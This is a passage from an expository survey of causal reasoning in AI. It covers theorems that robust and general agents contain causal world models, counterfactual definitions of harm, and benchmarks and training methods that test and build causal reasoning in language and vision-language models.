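An agent that chooses well under every intervention has in effect answered many questions about interventions, so its choices naturally contain information about them. This can make the theorem look circular, but Richens and Everitt find it surprising because each choice concerns only the utility, yet together the choices reveal how other variables affect one another, including variables the agent never observes.

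The most useful consequence is that no training method can guarantee low regret under all these changes if its data and assumptions do not determine the relevant causal structure. For example, a program trained only on records of salt and ice would not be guaranteed to pass the observer's tests. Richens and Everitt describe adapting to new conditions as involving a hidden causal discovery problem.

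*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, whereas the agent in the theorem receives the intervention as an input. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. This is a sound defence of the claim that a causal model is necessary. But the theorem does not cover how an agent notices that conditions have changed, which a deployed system also has to do.

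The original proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This is true of choosing a road that may be icy, but not of a robot that moves the objects around it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings, including agents that make a series of decisions with only a partial view of the environment.

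The most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under interventions on every variable in the environment. Few real systems need to be that robust. The pneumonia program that relies on region is unaffected by any change in the use of metal tokens, yet it contains no information about how hospitals use them. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes will have learned some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

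### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many different goals in an unchanging environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to the world without representing it internally.

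The environment in their theorem has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and the agent sees the current state in full. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

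|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. The observer gives the agent a goal that involves pushing the door 100 times and can be met in either of two ways: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. "More than r" is the better bet when r is small, and "at most r" is better when r is large. A perfect agent switches at r = 30, so the observer can infer that the probability of the door opening is about 0.3.

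For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error bound is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even with a failure rate of 90%, it is only about 0.022 at the greater depth. For rare events, however, the bound is large relative to the probability. If P is 0.001 and the failure rate is 10%, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.0047, nearly five times P. An agent could therefore meet this standard of competence while having learned almost nothing about a one-in-a-thousand accident.

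Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes do not need a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, because the agent can know which action is best without knowing them.

Even a perfect transition model can leave causal relations undetermined. Suppose the state includes the pressure in a tank and the reading on its gauge, which change in the same time step. The model gives the probability of each combination after each action, but those probabilities are consistent with either the pressure causing the reading or the reading causing the pressure. An agent that never touches the gauge can still plan perfectly. If someone jams the gauge, however, the agent needs to know that the reading doesn't affect the pressure. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to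 changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Success at many tasks in one environment is therefore weak evidence that an agent will cope when the environment changes.

### Decisions under uncertainty

The 2025 proof covers only agents that fully observe their environment and never choose actions at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Agents that randomise must still learn about their environment, but an observer can extract only a less accurate estimate from them. The proof for these agents also requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also showed that the result holds for agents that are competent at a much smaller set of goals.

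*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that an agent's regret be low on average, so the agent may do badly on some tasks. Its "selection theorems" infer an agent's internal structure from its performance. They treat prediction as a series of bets, each on whether some event will follow a fixed sequence of actions.

Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8. The right bet wins 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%. An agent that picks the wrong side with probability w wins 0.8 − 0.6w of the time, so its regret, as a share of the best result, is 0.75w. If its average regret on such bets is 3%, it picks the wrong side 4% of the time. But if the event has a probability of 0.51, the same regret allows it to pick the wrong side about three-quarters of the time. Low regret therefore shows that an agent usually picks the right side when one outcome is much more likely, but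 not when the two are almost equally likely.

The same reasoning shows when an agent needs a memory. A robot faces a closed door that looks the same on two occasions, but on one of them the robot has just seen someone lock it. A push opens the door with probability 0.8 if nobody has locked it and 0.2 if someone has, because the lock is unreliable. If the robot's memory does not distinguish the two occasions, it has to bet the same way on both, and its average regret is at least 37.5%.

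Simple bets show only whether the agent treats an event as more or less likely than not. To recover the probability itself, an observer has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and then vary those odds. Even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities is enough only for Pearl's second level, intervention. Nayebi proved that these probabilities generally do not determine counterfactuals, for much the same reason that no experiment could distinguish the two coin models described earlier. All these results also depend on the tasks, because an agent does not have to make a distinction that none of its tasks tests.

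### Does avoiding harm require counterfactuals?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that an agent cannot reliably avoid harming people unless it can reason about counterfactuals. They consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A saves 60% of those who would have died and has no effect on the rest. Treatment B cures 80% of all patients and kills 20%, whatever would have happened to them untreated. Out of 100 patients, the results are:

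| Without treatment | With treatment | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would live | Lives | 50 | 40 |
| Would die | Lives | 30 | 40 |
| Would die | Dies | 20 | 10 |
| Would live | Dies | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so an agent that considers only survival is indifferent between them. But B kills ten patients who would have lived, so most doctors would presumably prefer A.

Richens, Beard and Thompson define harm by comparison with a default action, here no treatment. Harm is the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, given what actually happened. Possible outcomes in which the person would have been worse off count as zero. Benefit is defined in the same way, but measures how much worse off the person would have been. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility, which is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3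 − 0 for A and 0.4 − 0.1 for B). To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from its utility. With λ = 1, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.7.

A developer could get the same result more simply by giving the agent a larger penalty for deaths after treatment B, but only until the treatments change. If a new version of A acts as B used to, and vice versa, the survival rates are still 80% for both, so the agent still chooses A, which now kills people who would have lived. Retraining does not help, because the outcome data are the same as before. Richens, Beard and Thompson proved more generally that for any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, some change in how actions produce outcomes will make that objective favour needlessly harmful actions. This holds provided that the person's utility depends enough on the outcome and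 that there are at least two alternatives to the default.

Penalising risk is no substitute either. In another of their examples, an assistant manages an investment with an uncertain return and can add a guaranteed $10 to it. A risk-averse assistant never adds the $10. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because its objective treats losses it causes the same as losses that would have happened anyway.

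It is difficult to find out how much harm an action does. A randomised trial of either treatment would show 50% survival without it and 80% with it. These figures are compatible with any rate of harm from 0% to 20%, so the trial cannot distinguish A from B without knowledge of how the treatments work. Richens, Beard and Thompson also applied their method to a model of doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, and found that a slightly lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment effect by only 2%. That estimate relies on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have fared without the drug.

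Richens and Everitt suggest that the causal models inside capable agents could support formal definitions of concepts such as harm. But their theorem recovers a model of the effects of interventions, and this definition of harm also needs counterfactuals. An agent could therefore meet their standard of robustness perfectly and still lack the information needed to tell A from B.

Some statisticians reject the counterfactual definition of harm altogether. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn have called the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that, when the outcome is death, following the definition will generally let more people die. Suppose an improved B saves 85% of patients. With λ = 1 it scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, so the agent still prescribes A, and five more patients in every hundred die than would with B. *Rejoinder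 to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine – an alternative perspective"* (2024) adds that, under the minimal assumptions of its opponents Mueller and Pearl, counterfactual and interventionist analyses always agree on whether a treatment is harmful if both use the same data.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, found that counting harmed patients can rank treatments in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment, and weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones, yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. This is a serious problem for a rule that counts only how many people are better or worse off. It does not carry over directly to the version with λ, which also accounts for how much worse off they are. With a fixed default,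 that version gives each treatment a single score, so its rankings cannot form a circle.

Avoiding harm therefore requires counterfactuals only under some definitions of harm. They are needed if killing a patient is considered worse than failing to save one, but not if only the number of survivors matters.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The robustness theorems show that if an agent is robust enough, its behaviour contains a causal model. Developers often want the converse, that giving an agent a causal model will make it robust. Richens and Everitt's third theorem establishes something like this, but only for an agent that has an accurate model of all the relevant variables, knows what has changed and chooses the best policy accordingly. In the hospital simulation, the model built on the correct graph did worse at the new hospital than one trained without a graph. *Learning Implicit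 Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tested world models for several interacting agents and found no direct gain from supplying the causal graph when the agents could see everything, although it helped when they could not.

The theorems also do not show that anyone can read the model. The Alignment Forum critique argues that "world model" is a misleading term, because the proofs show only that an outsider could reconstruct a model from the agent's choices. The agent may have no separate component that represents the world, just as someone who bets consistently need not be calculating expected utilities. Richens and colleagues accept that they proved only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They still see a safety benefit, because people could extract the model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. Their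 method worked on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states, even though those agents failed completely at some goals. For a household robot or a language-model agent, the observer would first have to decide what the states are, then get reliable answers to a very large number of artificial questions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives limits on how well an agent's past behaviour can predict its behaviour in new environments.

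It is also hard to know whether a real system meets the assumptions. Good results on a finite set of tests do not establish low regret under every intervention, and an agent can have a good average score but fail completely in a few conditions. The theorems are easier to apply in reverse. If an agent's behaviour reflects a wrong belief about what causes what, and the error is large enough to matter to its goal, some intervention will make it choose badly, and testers can look for that intervention.

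A causal model is also useful for any goal, including harmful ones. Richens and Everitt's third theorem holds for every utility function over the same variables, which they suggest may explain how general competence could emerge from narrow training. The ambulance program's model of salt and ice would work just as well for sending ambulances down the road where they were most likely to crash.

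## Can language and vision-language models answer causal questions?

An observer had to infer what the ambulance program had learned about salt and ice from its choices of road, whereas researchers can ask a language model directly. The model's answers are harder to interpret, because it can get a causal question right without doing any causal reasoning. The answer may have been in its training data, or the model may rely on wording that happens to correlate with the right answer. Neither helps much with a new question in new words, which the model has to answer by calculating from the information it has. An accuracy score alone does not show whether the model did this calculation.

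### The tests of 2023

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests models on causal questions that contain no facts about the world. Each question in its benchmark, Corr2Cause, lists the correlations among two to six lettered variables and rules out hidden variables. The model must decide whether a causal statement necessarily follows. If A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, the only graph that fits has arrows from A and B into C, so "A directly causes C" follows. If all three correlate, but A and C are independent given B, the arrows could run from A through B to C, from C through B to A, or from B to both, so "A directly causes B" does not follow.

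About 85% of the right answers in Corr2Cause were "no", so a model could get high accuracy by always answering "no". Jin and colleagues used the F1 score instead, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, against 20 for random guessing, and the best of 17 models scored 33. Further training on Corr2Cause questions raised one small model's score to 95, but it fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the causal statements and to 68 when they renamed the variables.

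Better prompts helped too. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led five models through a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs, one question per step. All five improved, and the results held up when the researchers renamed variables or reworded questions. Apparently the models could carry out the steps but did not combine them unless prompted.

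CLadder, another 2023 benchmark, covers all three of Pearl's levels. Each question contains a short story that specifies a causal graph and usually some probabilities, and the answer is yes or no. Some versions use nonsense words or reverse familiar facts. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested old and new models on 9,866 newly generated questions. Guessing would score about 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 71.0%. With reasoning switched on, which lets the model work through the problem before answering, GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model tested, scored 93.5%. These results date from October 2026.

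Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *Causal Parrots* that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the causal fact. They tested models on chains such as "A causes B, B causes C", asking whether A causes C. GPT-3 got 45% of 20 such questions right and GPT-4 got them all right, though Zečević and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had seen the questions in an earlier version of their paper. Worked examples in the prompt raised the Luminous model's score to 75%, but answering "yes" every time would also score 75%.

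### What a high CLadder score shows

CLadder's software can generate new questions on demand, which should prevent models from memorising the answers, but Clarke and colleagues found predictable patterns in every set it produces. Many questions about a treatment's average effect begin with the probability of the outcome without the treatment, followed by the probability with it. Comparing those two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, even when the question contains seven numbers. In questions about collider bias (a misleading correlation that appears when one selects cases by a common effect), the numbers don't affect the answer. It is "no" if the question asks whether one thing affects another, and "yes" if the question asks whether one thing has no effect on another.

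To see how far such patterns go, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, a few of the probabilities, and whether words like "increase" appeared. It scored 86.8%.

They also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background conditions and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without the probabilities, the answers should have been impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from the many copies of its data online.

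Their own breakdown by type of question does not fit that conclusion very well.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

Reasoning models seem to calculate many of these answers, while models that answer at once seem to depend more on patterns in the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol got three in ten collider bias questions wrong, though these should have been its easiest if it had learned the patterns, because the wording alone determines the answer. On deterministic counterfactuals, both GPT models got more than nine in ten right, while the random forest did no better than guessing. Reasoning also makes a large difference. GPT-5.5 scored only 81.4%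 when it had to answer at once, and a memorised pattern should not need much working out. These results don't rule out pattern matching, since large models may find subtler patterns than a random forest can.

The deletion tests show that models use other cues when the numbers are missing, but they don't establish that models ignore the numbers when they have them. CLadder accepts only yes or no, so a model cannot reply that the question has become unanswerable and has to guess. In a story about familiar things, a guess based on ordinary knowledge should beat chance.

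Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. Taken at face value, these results mean that success on CLadder does not transfer to CounterBench. But GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did hardly better than GPT-3.5, which is strange because the same models differ so much on CLadder. The one-word-answer prompt or CounterBench itself may partly explain the results.

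### A counterfactual question worked in full

Many tests that claim to measure counterfactual reasoning leave out abduction, the step of inferring the background factors from what happened. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, restored it by asking about short computer programs with a hidden value. One of their programs works as follows:

- R is a whole number from 2 to 8, which the computer picks at random and the model does not see.
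- If x is above 15 and R is below 5, the output is x + R.
- If x is above 15 and R is 5 or more, the output is R × x.
- If x is 15 or below, the output is R − x.

The causal graph has one arrow to the output from x and another from R. Suppose someone ran the program with x = 10 and got −4. What would the output have been with x = 20 and the same R?

1. Abduction: 10 is below 15, so the output was R − 10. Since that was −4, R was 6.
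2. Action: set x to 20 and keep R at 6.
3. Prediction: x is now above 15 and R is at least 5, so the output would have been 6 × 20 = 120.

A typical error is to skip the first step and assume a convenient value for R. In one answer that Vashishtha and colleagues reproduce, the model sets the hidden number to 3 on the grounds that the problem would otherwise be too complex. In our example, that would give 20 + 3 = 23. They also list trying every possible value as a failure, which seems harsh, because it is a good way to do the abduction when there are only seven values to try.

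Sometimes several hidden values are consistent with the first run's output. If the program returned only the remainder after division by 4, the first run would have returned 0, which fits both R = 2 and R = 6. The second run could then have returned 2 or 0, and a model must give both answers to get full marks. The table gives the percentage of questions for which models found the exact set of answers, as of October 2025.

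| Model | Short programs | Longer programs | Three hidden values | Programs with "while" loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

Each counterfactual question has an interventional version that reveals R, so the model only has to run the program. Vashishtha and colleagues report that reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect on the interventional versions but scored less than half on the counterfactuals. Their detailed results support "less than half" for o4-mini only on programs with three hidden values, but the gap between the two versions is still substantial. It probably comes from abduction and the need to find every answer that fits. It cannot come from an inability to read programs, because both versions use the same code.

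Vashishtha and colleagues also tried to train smaller models in this skill. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to copy a stronger model's worked solutions raised its score on short programs from 13.9% to 59.0%, but lowered its score on "while" loops, which were absent from the training data, from 3.3% to 2.1%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, brought the scores to 67.8% and 8.1%. It also improved results on word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unseen service fee. The skill therefore transferred to some extent, although 8.1% is still very low.

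### Which stage goes wrong?

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divided the task of answering counterfactual questions from 11 datasets into four stages: identifying the variables, drawing the causal graph, identifying what the question changes, and predicting the consequences. At each stage, they gave the model the correct answers to the earlier stages so that mistakes did not carry over. The datasets cover text, images, mathematics and code, and the seven models included GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

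Models mostly scored above 90 out of 100 at drawing the graph, and were also good at spotting the change. They had more trouble identifying the variables, especially the mediator, which is the intermediate step through which a cause has its effect. They also had trouble predicting outcomes:

| Dataset | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday "what if" questions in text | 88.0 | 75.2 | 63.5 |
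| Matching images with text | 70.1 | 51.5 | 42.7 |
| Writing code | 69.4 | 47.3 | 39.2 |

Combining specialised tools, such as an object detector for images, with prompts for step-by-step reasoning raised the final scores by about 5 to 14 points.

The high scores for graphs are weak evidence of causal understanding. The questions all use one template with the same four kinds of variable, and Yang and colleagues themselves attribute the scores to the simple rules for connecting those variables. The outcome stage also has a problem, because their example question is interventional by the standard of Vashishtha and colleagues, despite its counterfactual wording. In the example, a low-income student without tutoring studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. They say that with tutoring, the student would have studied nine hours and scored 85. Their formula computes the 85 from income,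 tutoring and the new study time. It does not use the student's actual score, and it has no background factor for an unusually able student or an easy exam.

Scoring answers is also difficult when a question has no single right answer. In one case, a marathon runner collapses, and Yang and colleagues count "overexertion" as a mistake because the expected mediator is dehydration. *The Illusion of What If* (August 2026) tests longer written answers to open-ended counterfactual questions, and scores both their chain of causes and the range of consequences they cover. GPT-5.5 came first and Claude Opus 4.7 second on both measures, but all the models were far from perfect.

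### Questions about images and video

With images, a model has to find the variables before it can reason about them. Komanduri, Bhaila and Wu (2025), in *CausalVLBench*, used pictures of three simulated systems: a pendulum that casts a shadow, a leaking glass of water, and a robot arm with coloured lights. They tested eight open models and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no human comparison in the main results. Gemini's scores without worked examples, from June 2025, were:

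| Task | Pendulum | Water | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which variables affect which | 100% | 91.6% | 73.2% |
| Find which variable someone changed between two pictures | 39.4% | 37.6% | 10.5% |
| Predict every variable after a change | 83.4% | 80.3% | 97.0% |

Komanduri and colleagues explain that copying the starting values inflates models' scores for predicting the results of a change, which makes prediction look easier than noticing what changed. Each system has four variables. Changing the length of the shadow affects none of the others, so a model that repeats all four starting values is 75% right without any reasoning. Most models did notably worse when the researchers scored only the variables downstream of the change.

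Removing the causal graph from the prompt usually lowered scores, sometimes only slightly. But Gemini became significantly better at finding the changed variable in the robot-arm pictures, so a model given a correct graph will not necessarily use it well.

*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) uses videos of real situations instead of simulations. Its questions include what will happen next, what would happen if someone acted differently, and how to reach a goal. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the dataset's design discourages shortcuts based on wording, and the best models did significantly worse than people, particularly on anticipation and hypothetical questions.

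Newer tests point to a similar weakness. When *CCRV-Bench* (2026) added constraints to causal questions about images, the scores of 14 models fell by an average of 12.7 points for identifying a causal relation and 22.3 points for predicting the outcome of an intervention. Models seem to recognise causal relations more reliably than they use them to make predictions.

Other benchmarks also examine how a model explains its answer. *CaST-Bench* (2026) asks models to link a chain of causes to specific times and places in a video. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) pairs more than 3,000 questions with causal graphs drawn by experts, and measures how well a model's written reasoning matches the graphs. This can reveal when a model gives a right answer with a wrong explanation, but even a correct explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

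### Telling recall from calculation

The standard way to test whether a model is relying on recalled facts is to use invented names or reverse the facts. For example, a story in which smoking prevents cancer should mislead a model that relies on memory. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on CLadder's nonsense stories and 95.2% on those that contradict common sense, almost the same as on ordinary ones, so recalled facts cannot explain its score. Recall matters more when the question is about the real world. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (Feng, Qu and colleagues) studied two models whose training text is public and found that they were good at recognising causal relations that appear often in that text.

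But invented names do not remove patterns in the wording. The random forest did well on CLadder without any information about what the variables meant. Rewording is a better control, and it exposed the model that had scored 95 on Corr2Cause. Clarke and colleagues also recommend comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the benchmark's public data. If the classifier does almost as well, a high score is weak evidence of reasoning.

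To test whether a model calculates its answer, researchers can change a premise so that the right answer changes while almost everything else stays the same. If the first output in the program above had been −7 instead of −4, R would have been 3 and the answer would be 23 instead of 120. A model that always assumes R = 3 would get this version right and the original wrong, so researchers need many such pairs. A video benchmark on Meta's *Leaderboard* applies the same idea by pairing nearly identical videos for which the same question has opposite answers. A model that uses only the question's wording will get one of each pair wrong.

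### Can text teach a model about causes?

A language model trained only on text could still learn causal facts, because, as Zečević and colleagues point out, some text states them. For example, one could learn that temperature falls with altitude by analysing measurements from many mountains or by reading an encyclopedia. Under the causal hierarchy theorem, observational data alone cannot determine the effects of interventions. This limits what can be inferred from the measurements, but it does not rule out learning an experiment's result by reading about it.

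Zečević and colleagues still conclude that language models "cannot be causal", because reciting a result is not the same as understanding it. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which counts a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, wherever that answer came from. Their practical worry is more convincing, that a model that only recites will repeat the false causal claims in its training text along with the true ones.

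The conjecture that models succeed only by recalling causal facts also looks too strong now. The answers to thousands of newly generated programs are very unlikely to have been in o4-mini's training text, yet the model got 90.2% of the longer ones exactly right. If "causal facts" included general rules for working through a program, the conjecture would apply equally to a student who learned the rules from a textbook.

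These tests supply the causal mechanism, however, so a model can calculate perfectly from the equations in a question and still be wrong about how salt affects ice or how a drug affects patients. To learn such effects, a model trained only on text depends on someone having done the right experiment and reported it accurately, or on assumptions that allow it to draw causal conclusions from other data.

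An agent can also run its own experiments, so the theorem does not limit it to associations. But it has to choose an experiment that distinguishes between the possible explanations, and then trust the result over what it has read. Benchmarks that supply all the information in the question do not test either ability.

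## How are causal methods built into multimodal models?

Vision-language models learn mostly from photographs and videos with accompanying text. Almost none of this material shows the same scene with and without a deliberate change. Developers have tried to fill this gap by editing the training examples, correcting the scores the model uses to choose its answer, or changing how the model represents a scene internally. Most of these methods raise benchmark scores, but they also tend to add data, training or parameters, so a higher score alone does not show that causal structure helped.

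### Counterfactual training pairs

Counterfactual training data remove shortcuts that let a model match captions with images while ignoring details. For example, a model in training can often match the caption "a red apple on a table" with the right photograph by looking for an apple and ignoring its colour, because few of the other images contain an apple. If the developer adds a copy of the photograph in which only the apple's colour is changed, to green, the model must use colour to tell which of the two fits the caption.

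Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CF-VLM*, produced such copies with a language model, which wrote the altered descriptions, and an image generator, which drew them. Each edit changes one attribute of an object, such as its colour, position or number, or changes an event, such as hitting a ball to missing it. The model gives every image and caption a similarity score S, and the training penalty for an edited image is

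max(0, S(edited image, caption) − S(original image, caption) + m).

If the original image scores 0.30, the edited image scores 0.25 and the margin m is 0.2, the penalty is 0.15. The penalty is zero once the original scores at least 0.2 higher.

The table gives results for Qwen-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three benchmarks that test whether a model detects changed objects, attributes and relations.

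| Further training | ConMe | ARO | VL-Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 79.9% | 86.6% |
| Ordinary image-caption pairs | 82.6% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Altered captions | 84.1% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| Edited images (CF-VLM) | 87.6% | 93.2% | 90.6% |

Edited images seem to help more than altered captions, but they also doubled the amount of training data. Every penalty that uses them requires them to score lower than the originals, so a model could reduce the penalty by learning to recognise generated images, regardless of what the edit changed. One penalty requires the original pair to score higher than an edited image with its own correct caption, although both pairs match. A useful control would be to train on the same number of images with edits that leave the caption correct, such as a new tablecloth. If those images helped as much, the gain would come from variety.

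Older results suggest that much of the benefit of added training examples comes from their variety. VQA-CP is a benchmark of questions about images in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) compares methods on it, including several that add training examples. A standard model scored 39.7%. Two methods that altered the words and objects that determine the answer reached 59.0% and 61.7%, but one that swapped in a different image reached 57.6%. The methods differ in other ways too, but most of the improvement apparently did not require knowing which object mattered.

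### Training on the change in the answer

In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) give each edited image its own correct answer. One model plans an edit, an image editor makes it, and another model checks that the answer has changed while the question and the rest of the scene still fit. They made 2,365 training pairs this way.

Sun and colleagues use pairs of images in distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the word probabilities of a "teacher". They found that a student can give the same answer as its teacher while relying on different parts of the image, so they added a training term for how the probabilities change between the two images.

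Suppose the teacher gives "red" a probability of 0.9 for the original apple and 0.2 for the edited one, and gives "green" 0.1 and 0.8. Dividing each word's probability for the original by its probability for the edited image gives 4.5 for "red" and 0.125 for "green", or 0.97 and 0.03 when rescaled to add up to one. A student biased towards "red" might give "red" 0.9 and 0.8, and "green" 0.1 and 0.2. Its rescaled ratios are 0.69 and 0.31, and training moves them towards the teacher's. A bias towards "red" that adds equally to the student's raw scores for both images cancels out in the rescaled ratios, so this term trains only the response to the edit.

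Sun and colleagues' method raised the average score of a student with 4 billion parameters on seven standard benchmarks from 77.3% to 81.0%, compared with 79.8% for the distillation method they started from. On their own test of edited images, pair accuracy rose from 47.6% to 65.8%, compared with 60.6% for the earlier method. The student beat DeepSeek-V4.1, which has 552 billion parameters, by 22.4 points on this test, but the same process produced the training and test pairs. The 1.2-point gain over the earlier method on the standard benchmarks is more informative. Training on the same pairs with and without the new term would show how much of that gain comes from the term.

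The checker accepts a pair only if the answer changes. The pairs therefore do not train the student to keep its answer when an irrelevant detail changes, which counterfactual training is also supposed to teach.

### Image generators that follow a causal graph

Changing exactly one thing can produce an impossible picture. If an editor moves a lamp but leaves a pendulum's shadow where it was, the edited image teaches the model something false about light. A generator built on a structural causal model avoids this by going through Pearl's three steps:

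1. Abduction: an encoder estimates the lamp's position, the pendulum's angle and the remaining background factors, such as the texture of the wall, from the original picture.
2. Action: the developer sets the lamp's position to a new value.
3. Prediction: the model recalculates the shadow, which depends on the lamp, and keeps the angle and the background factors. A decoder then draws the new picture.

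The causal graph determines what should change along with the edited variable and what should stay the same. For a cow on grass, the graph has no arrow from the background to the animal, so the generator can put the same cow on a beach. As with other explicit causal methods, someone has to supply a correct graph. Researchers can test whether the graph matters by training the model on equally many images generated with the arrows removed or reversed, and checking whether it does worse.

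### Subtracting what the question alone suggests

Another approach keeps the biased training data and corrects the model's scores when it answers. On an early benchmark, a model could get nearly 90% of questions beginning "Do you see a ..." right by always answering "yes". Niu and colleagues treated this bias as a direct effect of the question on the answer and subtracted it from the model's scores.

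Let q be the question, v the image and k the information that the model gets by combining them. Z(q, v, k) is the score of a possible answer, and an asterisk means that the model has not received that input. Then:

total effect = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*)

direct effect of the question = Z(q, v\*, k\*) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*)

total effect − direct effect = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v\*, k\*).

The term for no inputs cancels, leaving the answer's ordinary score minus the score it would have had from the question alone. The model chooses the answer with the largest difference.

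For example, a network is given a picture of green bananas and the question "What colour are the bananas?" It has one branch that receives only the question, one that receives only the image, and one that receives both. One version of the method adds the three branch scores and takes log σ of the sum, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A branch without its inputs gives every answer the same constant, 0 in this invented example.

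| | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Question branch | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Other two branches together | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary score: log σ of the total | −0.313 | −0.474 |
| Score from the question alone | −0.127 | −1.313 |
| Difference | −0.186 | 0.839 |

The ordinary score is higher for "yellow", because bananas usually are, and the corrected score is higher for "green". When the image supports two answers equally, the formula also gives a higher score to the one that the question made less likely. For example, if the other branches supported both colours equally, with 1.5 each, "green" would score 0.839 and "yellow" 0.097.

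That preference is very useful on VQA-CP, where the usual answers change between training and testing. The method raised one model's accuracy there from 38.5% to 55.1%. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 42.9% to 90.6%, but only from 12.8% to 21.5% on number questions and from 43.2% to 45.6% on other questions. On VQA v2, an ordinary benchmark without this change, the method lowered the same model's accuracy from 63.1% to 60.9%.

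In the ablations, most of the gain came from training. The original model scored 37.1% in Niu and colleagues' rerun. Training it with the extra branches but answering without them gave 48.3%, and the subtraction added the remaining 6.8 points. The subtraction also depended heavily on the assumption that a model without inputs scores all answers equally. Accuracy fell to 38.1% when the researchers used the answer frequencies in the training data instead, and to 27.5% when they let the network learn the values freely. The causal formula is the same in all three cases and does not determine which assumption is right.

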